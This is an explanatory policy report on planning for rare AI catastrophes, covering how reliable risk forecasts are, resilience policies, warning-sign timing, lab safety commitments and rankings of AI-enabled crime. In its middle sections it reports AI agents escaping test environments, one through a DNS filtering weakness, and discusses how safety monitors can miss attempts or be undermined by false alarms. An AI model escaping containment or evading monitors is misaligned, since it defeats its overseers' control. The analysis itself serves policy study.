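Expected loss has the same problem if the harm has no limit. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula for harm that Weitzman used before adding a minimum, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. NECSI's *Precautionary Principle*, a complex-systems institute's summary of the argument about ruin, accepts this kind of conclusion and holds that even large and likely benefits can't outweigh a small chance of infinite harm.

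Letting the worst outcome decide can also leave a society unprepared for its other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spent everything on preventing one catastrophe, it would have nothing left for those highly likely hazards.

One solution is to put a large but finite value on survival, as Weitzman did. If survival is valued at 1,000 times consumption, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would justify giving up only about a millionth of consumption. Another solution is to consider only credible threats, as Gardiner does. But Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a rough judgement of its probability.

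The threat of an AI catastrophe would pass any reasonable test of credibility. In the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, the median estimate that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts in 2022 and 5% among a broader panel of experts in 2026. But a planner who takes the threat seriously because of such estimates has little reason to ignore them when choosing between preparing and halting.

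## Whether estimates of rare AI catastrophes should guide policy

A planner who doubts that preparation would work might do nothing if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.3%, but halt AI development if it were 10%. Published estimates differ by at least that much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use any of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses, and that stating them as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

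### No reference class, theory or track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom. If it stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, many people lose something useful, and they are entitled to a reason that they could not reasonably reject. An expert's estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe is such a reason only if the expert can show where the estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources: past cases, a tested theory, and the judgement of someone with a good forecasting record.

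Car insurers can draw on millions of past accidents, though their estimate for one driver might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare. Political forecasters have less to go on, but when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, whether developers can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. Small AI disasters don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has killed far too few people to give the kind of trend analysts can draw for terrorism, and that any trend would describe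 today's systems.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past catastrophes to study. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is the estimate of how much computing power AGI needs. That estimate depends on much less certain assumptions about the brain, and it can't be used to predict whether people would stay in control.

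The only remaining basis for these estimates is judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. The participants' written reasons were mostly stories about what a superintelligent AI might do, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think those stories were better informed than anyone else's. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They set aside possible reasons the estimates could be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to prove the case.

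The lack of a reference class is not a decisive objection by itself. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a long dispute about whether unique events can be given probabilities. One side replies that every event is unique in some way, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The hundredfold spread in estimates is a harder objection to answer, because it remained after well-informed people had argued for months.

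They don't object to forecasts of ordinary AI milestones, which come often enough for forecasters to build a track record. The tournament included some of these forecasts.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four concerned AI results that did occur, and both groups had thought all four unlikely:

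| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four results better than the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between two and four.

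The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, for example. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse than either.

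Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such a record is therefore weak evidence of how well people can forecast catastrophes, since a formula that always predicts "no catastrophe" would be right every year until one happened.

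People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about AI, or about the other long-run risks, than people who did badly. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. This does not show that the catastrophe estimates are too high or too low.

The four AI questions have some bearing on the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates rose when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Correcting their mistake about the speed of AI progress should raise the estimates, though probably not to the experts' level. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about what powerful AI would do once it existed, which none of the 38 questions tested.

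### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Suppose 300 similar, independent cases pass without a disaster. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 300 cases without an event, the rate could still be about 1%, and it would take 3,000 to bring the limit down to 0.1%. For a yearly risk, each case is a year. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would lower the odds of a 1% yearly rate, compared with a 0.1% rate, by less than a tenth, assuming AI stayed the same throughout.

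Scoring rules do little to help. If the true rate is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score rises by:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

A forecaster who correctly said 1% would score about 0.0099 on average, so the tenfold mistake makes the score less than 1% worse. The logarithmic score is harsher. It charges each forecaster −ln(q), where q is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and here the mistake makes the expected score 25% worse. The logarithmic score also treats the two directions of error differently:

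| True rate | Forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

Forecasters receive about twice the penalty for underestimating by a factor of ten as for overestimating by the same factor, and an infinite penalty if they say 0% and the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gives an unsure forecaster a reason to answer near the top of their range.

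They use a thought experiment to show how long such a bias could stay hidden. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, an organiser would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

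Those numbers are large mainly because of the set-up. Only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1%, and because the forecasters answer different questions, luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true chances between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. An organiser could find that many in weather, insurance and public health. This would show who estimates small probabilities well, though a forecaster who does well in those fields may still be wrong about AI.

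The organiser would have to include disasters that were forecast but did not happen. Looking only at those that did happen would favour whoever always predicts the worst, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) warns that evaluating forecasts of extreme events has many such pitfalls.

Yes-or-no questions also leave out how bad an event would be. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), part of a dispute between Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, argues that the chance of passing a threshold is a poor guide to the expected loss beyond it. For example, two risks could each have a 1% chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. If the first follows a fat-tailed curve, its average loss above the threshold might be $200 billion, while a slightly fatter tail could give the second an average of $1.1 trillion. A finance ministry with an accurate 1% forecast could therefore still misjudge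 the expected loss by a factor of more than five.

### Better ways to ask for small probabilities

People asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, so "1%" may just mean "very unlikely". Researchers can show them the known chances of other rare events for comparison, or ask for odds such as 1 in 10,000. The Forecasting Research Institute used both methods at once in the survey where the public's estimate of extinction risk fell sharply, so the result doesn't show which method lowered the estimate or whether the lower estimate was more accurate. Questions with known answers, such as the yearly chance of dying in a lightning strike, would be a fairer test of both methods.

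Expressing a chance as odds can also bias readers. In *1-in-X bias*, psychologists showed 975 adults the chance of catching a disease, written in different forms. People thought 1 in 12 was more likely than 3 in 36, though the two are equal. Odds may make it easier for forecasters to write down a very small chance, but also make that chance seem bigger to the minister who reads it.

Another remedy is to split the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. Each step is more likely than the catastrophe, and people can see which steps they disagree about. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used this method to put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He argued that averages are misleading when the probability of each step is very uncertain.

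Suppose a catastrophe takes three independent steps, and a forecaster thinks the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, with no idea which. The average for each step is 50%, so the overall chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Yet in half of the eight possible combinations, the overall chance is below 1%. Using the geometric mean for each step, 30%, gives an overall chance of 2.7%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers argued about which average to use. Planners should use 12.5% to calculate expected loss, because any of the combinations could be the real one, including the worst, which has a 73% chance of catastrophe. The 2.7% figure is closer to a typical combination, but a planner who budgeted for it would be underprepared.

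Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities can unintentionally lower the estimate. If ten steps each have a true chance of 99% but cautious forecasters say 90%, they get 35% overall instead of 90%. The result also leaves out catastrophes that could happen in other ways.

The method works better where researchers can measure the steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a language model produces a particular harmful output, at rates as low as one in a billion. The researchers can run the model repeatedly to check each step.

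The last remedy is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used to reward people for predicting one another's answers. In tests on the effects of COVID-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it works only if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. There is little evidence to find about human extinction from AI, and the 2022 medians are now public, so the easiest way to win a second tournament might be to copy those medians. The COVID-19 tests don't resolve this objection, because people who worked harder on those questions had real data to examine.

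### Whether AI forecasters do better on rare events

AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the Automated AI Risk Outlook already publishes their catastrophe estimates. But ForecastBench consists of yes-or-no questions, mostly about fairly ordinary events. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested forecasts of fast-growing trends that might suddenly break.

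Researchers asked up to 29 AI models for a range of possible values, including a high figure that the true value should exceed only 10% of the time. In one test, they gave each model the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics as a plain list of numbers and asked it to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The epidemics peaked and fell after a public health measure. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy (−1 would mean that accuracy always fell as ability rose). When the numbers instead grew linearly before the same kind of crash, more capable models did better (+0.61).

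The problem was in the high figures. Stronger models recognised exponential growth more readily and extended it further, so their forecasts missed by much more when the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation, and 1,339 measles outbreaks that they had not selected for severity. In a forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

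Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but did not change it for hyperinflation. Ordinary scoring would not have shown any of this. When the researchers converted forecasts from a strategy game into yes-or-no answers at a single threshold and graded them with the Brier score, the more capable models did better.

This is good evidence that a high score on ForecastBench doesn't guarantee good judgement about extremes. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophes, because the models in the risk outlook are newer, search the web and answer questions about events instead of continuing a list of numbers. The models tested here also overestimated growth, whereas forecasts of AI progress have so far been too low. But METR's time horizons follow the same kind of curve that these models misjudged, so if AI progress stalls, the strongest AI forecasters may be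 the slowest to allow for it.

### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense for a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend research to reduce uncertainty about AI and, for catastrophic risks, "resilience". A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) divides their resilience policies into four groups:

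- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political means to defend against attacks
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that assume AI stays under human control

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains how policy could build resilience, which it defines as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When computer worms first spread across the internet, the lasting answer was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported security flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to get programs that search for flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained from these programs because they had better access to the systems they were protecting than attackers did. To prepare for AI risks, the essay proposes extending this kind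 of security help to schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

The alternative, keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, depends on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan expect models that anyone can download to match the best private ones within months, and a cheaper training method could remove the barrier altogether. To maintain it, governments would need more and more control over research and publishing. A society that had relied on the barrier would be badly prepared when it failed.

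They admit that resilience has attracted little money. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected defence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), and said it must become central. The essay also gives more weight to fast progress than the 2025 essay, which rejected a rapid "takeoff". Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to automating its own research, partly as an early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

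Most of this advice is sound at almost any level of risk, and hospitals need better computer security anyway. It is most convincing for attacks by people, the cases the essays cover in detail. It is less useful against an escaped model that finds new flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

### The probability that remains

People who favour numerical forecasts can reply that resilience policies also rely on an unstated probability, as any budget does. If officials require every policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, they give catastrophe no weight when choosing between policies.

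Take the £20 million-a-year programme for finding escaped models. Suppose that it also catches criminals' AI agents, and that this is worth £15 million a year. If the risk of a major escape is negligible, the programme loses £5 million a year and fails the test. If it would prevent £50 billion of damage from an escape, it is worth having whenever the yearly chance is above:

£5 million ÷ £50 billion = 0.01%

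Policies that assume AI will stay under human control depend on a similar judgement about likelihood. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, objects to classing some dangers as "speculative" and then giving that whole category low priority.

A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about likelihood with no track record behind it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus makes the more practical argument that forecasters who write down probabilities can be held to account for their shorter-term predictions about AI, and that officials can use those forecasts alongside scenarios and written arguments.

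Probability estimates can still cause harm when policymakers use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that people may treat a low forecast as no risk and behave less carefully. It also quotes Tetlock and his co-authors, who call better short-run forecasting and contingency planning for extreme risks "complementary", so even leading advocates of forecasting don't expect it to replace preparation.

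How much the unreliability matters depends on what the government wants to do. For the programme, officials need to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.01% a year. The superforecasters of 2022, the less worried group, gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.03% a year. An escape that did £100 billion of damage would be much smaller and presumably more likely. Even if their estimate were three times too high, the programme would still be worth its cost. A sceptic could object that a threefold margin is too small when the estimates differ a hundredfold, but the programme restricts hardly anyone, so it has much less need of a justification that everyone must accept.

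That demand is much stronger for a halt. If preparation would fail, then on the invented figures, a halt is the better choice only when the chance of catastrophe is above 7.5%. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% is well below that threshold, and the experts' estimate of 12% is well above it. No record of past forecasts can yet show which group is closer.

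## Whether preparation can wait for warning signs

A government that doesn't know whose forecast to believe could put off expensive decisions until it has better evidence. Meanwhile, it would spend a little on monitoring AI systems, agree on which warning signs matter, and act if one appeared. If the danger never came, the government would have saved most of the money and restricted almost nobody. People who want to start earlier expect the signs to come late, to be open to dispute, or to be known only to AI companies.

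### The timing test

Waiting is safe only if the warning comes earlier than the time needed to prepare. Officials also need time to hear about the sign, agree what it means and approve the spending, so the full test is:

time from sign to danger > time to notice and decide + time to build

Suppose it takes 24 months to build the means to find an escaped model and shut it down, because Parliament has to pass a law and an agency has to train staff. If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold (2⁶) in that time. To be ready when AI can do tasks that take a person a month (167 hours), the government has to start when AI can do tasks that take 2.6 hours (167 ÷ 64). METR's estimate of the time horizon for February 2026 was already 12 hours. Nobody knows what task length would make an escape dangerous, so the one-month threshold is only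 an illustration.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Start building when AI can do tasks of | Same, if deciding takes another six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256-fold | 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2.6 hours | 55 minutes |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 15.5 hours | 8.6 hours |

A government that first considered the matter in February 2026 would have been in time only at the slowest rate, and only if it had decided within a few months.

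By the same arithmetic, a government could wait more safely if it passed the law and trained the staff in advance. Only four months of work would then remain, and the length of tasks AI can handle would only double in that time, so the government could wait until AI handled tasks of about 84 hours. Early money therefore does the most good when officials spend it on whatever takes longest.

Waiting for warning signs can also mean missing a temporary opportunity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people who repair computer systems more than people who attack them. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells AI tools, but a hospital that waited for a serious attack before fixing its software would still have missed the window.

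### The costs of preparing too early and too late

Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise the rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing centres and technical staff, which are useful anyway.

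Premature regulation does harm that is hard to see. Large companies can afford compliance better than start-ups can, and limits on freely downloadable models leave more power with a few developers. Badly drafted rules could also block tools that defenders need. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so officials may give these losses too little weight.

How the two sides balance depends heavily on the price of the precaution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country will need its £20 million-a-year programme for finding escaped models within ten years, and that the programme would prevent £50 billion of damage. A government that waits for a sign avoids the £200 million cost in nine cases out of ten, for an average saving of £180 million. But it suffers the damage whenever the sign comes too late. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a late warning is below:

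£180 million ÷ (10% × £50 billion) = 3.6%

Few people would trust the warning that much. The case for waiting is stronger for a halt to AI development that costs £150 billion. Waiting saves £135 billion on average, so even if every warning came too late, starting the halt early would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than £1.35 trillion of damage.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies in a similar way. Some are worth having whenever powerful AI arrives, such as the ability to test AI systems and track their progress. Others make sense only on a particular timetable. Strict safety rules in the next year or two assume that AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it isn't. They also match different policies to different kinds of evidence:

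| Policy | Evidence to act on | What a government needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A dangerous ability shown in tests, before the model goes on sale | Access to unreleased models and people able to test them |
| Support for research, computing and training | None, since steady funding works best | Budgets that last for years |
| Help for displaced workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Money for unemployment insurance and places on retraining courses |

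They advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timetables when planning for security. Help for workers can wait for evidence more safely than the other preparations, but it takes years of legislation to set up and would come too late if AI replaced a large share of office workers at once.

### Two sample triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reviewing a plan. They would expect planners to reconsider any strategy that assumes AGI is far off if AI completed several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

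The software trigger has probably been met for work that a computer can check. Extending METR's February estimate of 12 hours to early December gives about 68 hours if the time horizon doubles every four months and about 120 if it doubles every three, compared with about 80 hours in two working weeks. These figures are for a 50% success rate, but the trigger doesn't specify a rate, so an official who required 95% could reasonably say it hasn't been met.

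Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what counts as research. According to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), Anthropic disclosed that by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But one argument in the discussion of researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of that figure was that code that is easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

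Suppose coding took half the time of a research project and became eight times faster, while the other half took as long as before. The project would take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or 56%, of the original time, so research would be only 1.8 times as fast. AI has passed the halfway mark in coding at Anthropic, but the company has published nothing showing that AI has done so for research as a whole.

Sarma and colleagues warn against tying a fixed response to such triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They prefer to use indicators to prompt a fresh assessment, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. That is sensible when there is time for an assessment, but in the timing test, each month spent on one leaves the government less time to act.

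### How if-then commitments work

AI developers have written their own triggers. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

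OpenAI applied the higher level for the first time on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this earlier and ran more tests before deciding. The commitment worked much as written, with stronger safeguards added after the evidence came in. But the dangerous ability existed before OpenAI confirmed it, so a government that began building its defences on 1 September would have started late.

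### OpenAI's pauses

A series of incidents led OpenAI to pause some of its training in 2026. In July, models taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI introduced a monitoring system, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. According to Fortune (2026), the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

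Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports that the next incident, on 20 September, began when an AI agent was looking for information inside a closed test environment. The agent found a weakness in how the environment filtered DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later.

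According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run involving the escape, even though the agent's training already penalised such behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the pause. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied with its safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

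This incident is the best available evidence for waiting. A developer noticed a sign within minutes, stopped, made repairs and resumed 11 days later. However, it had installed the alarm only because of the more serious breach in July, and its own engineers could make the technical repairs in days. A government that needed a new law would have had no measures ready to use. It would also have started later if it had relied on public information, because OpenAI did not announce the incident until 25 September.

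### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a danger that has no single moment of escape. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up and further acceleration looks likely.

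*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened at least once and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

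Acting on expectations is a reasonable answer to the timing problem. Test scores reveal faster research only after the research has produced a better model, so a company that waits for them will always react late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how large a speed-up it expects or when. It also removed evidence from METR's public assessment, including forecasts for future models.

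The measurements were also disputed. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from unpublished figures in the same report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this. METR later estimated a range of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its findings on automated research, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a staff survey.

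Meeting the threshold did not lead to a pause. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans more security research, more systematic testing of its models, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them unless others do too. In the 10 November filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. An if-then commitment saves time only if the company has decided in advance how it will respond, and Anthropic had decided only part of its response.

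### Different thresholds and missing information

Developers choose their own thresholds, so one company can stop while another continues. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, although Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training after incidents of its own. Companies can also change their rules. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this quickly, but a government that tied its plans to a company's threshold would have to keep checking whether the threshold had changed.

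In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal, under which all developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI passed an agreed limit. One measure of progress would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not specified the limit or how a developer would pass the check.

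Shared thresholds would make stopping less of a disadvantage, since a company's rivals would have to stop too, but they would also give each company a reason to cheat. According to Long, Anthropic has pointed out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

Even the victims of an incident may not notice the warning signs. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber security tests in July and August and disclosed three cases in which models had escaped their test environments. Two companies whose systems the models had reached noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so an agency waiting for reports from victims would have missed both.

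### False alarms

A sensitive monitoring system can produce so many false alarms that people stop responding. Suppose it checks 100,000 AI sessions a day, one of which is a real attempt to escape. It catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. Staff would face about 100 false alarms for each real one, and after a few weeks they might naturally assume that the next alarm was false too.

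OpenAI's rule is to pause work unless staff can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. This protects against neglected alarms, but it also gives busy staff a reason to dismiss alarms too readily, because any alarm they can't resolve in time stops the work. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attempts. Even at its current sensitivity, the system may miss some, because it relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. According to Fortune, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing.

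If a government announced an emergency review each time AI beat a famous test, and nothing bad followed, people would probably pay less attention to the next review. The government could reduce this risk by matching its response to the strength of the warning sign. A weak sign might lead to a week of extra testing, and only several independent signs would justify restrictions on companies.

### Low-regret measures

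About 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed what the US government could do without a confident forecast at a meeting in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published in January, lists six options based on the discussion, though individual participants did not necessarily endorse them:

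- Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and agree on observable signs that it is getting close.
- Give the government its own ability to test AI systems and set safety standards.
- Rehearse crises, including the loss of control of an AI system.
- Set up secure channels through which developers can report incidents without fear of an unclear or punitive response.
- Create a coordination centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
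- Work more closely with allies, especially those that supply AI chips and equipment.

The federation organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for the work, but these options are much milder than the ban on superintelligence that the institute wants. Most of them would help a government pass the timing test, because testing and reporting channels would give earlier warning, while rehearsals and a coordination centre would speed up decisions and responses.

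These measures cost little compared with a halt, but the meeting's term for them, "no-regrets", is too strong. A new centre needs staff whom other agencies also want, and a badly chosen definition could direct attention to the wrong systems. The list also omits the legal power to order a shutdown, which may take longer to obtain than anything on it.

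## Rare AI developments in policing and national security

Police forces and security agencies would handle much of the response to an AI crisis. They and the researchers who advise them have tried several of the main planning methods on AI, and some of their forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

### Ranking AI-enabled crimes

In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop on how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. The 31 participants came from universities, companies and public bodies such as the police. In groups of four to six, they rated possible crimes on four scales:

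- Harm: how badly the crime would hurt victims or society, assuming it succeeded.
- Criminal profit: how far it would achieve the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible it would be with the technology available.
- Difficulty of defeat: how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

For each scale, a group sorted the crimes on a board with 16 spaces, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only one crime could get the top rating and one the bottom, so the groups concentrated on the extremes. The organisers averaged the ratings, put the four scales on a common footing and combined them:

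threat score = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how bad it would be.

In an invented example, an attack on a city's water supply scores 3 for harm, 2 for profit, −3 for achievability and 1 for difficulty of defeat. Harm and profit add up to 5, and achievability and difficulty of defeat add up to −2. The threat score is the lower sum, −2. A phishing scheme with sums of 3 and 2 scores 2. Making the water attack ten times as deadly would multiply its expected loss by ten but leave its threat score at −2, because harm counts only toward the higher sum. The workshop's list therefore helps identify crimes that are both feasible and harmful, but it is little help with low-probability, high-impact outcomes.

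The organisers published the results in 2020. They described 20 crimes, although they gave the total as 18 in their summary. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first, with high ratings on all four scales. The rest of the top group was driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The bottom group included AI-assisted stalking, fake reviews and small robots that slip through letterboxes to steal keys, with forged art and music ranked last.

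### How the ranking has held up

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to impersonate his colleagues. Europol warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that voice cloning and live video fakes were enabling new kinds of fraud, extortion and identity theft.

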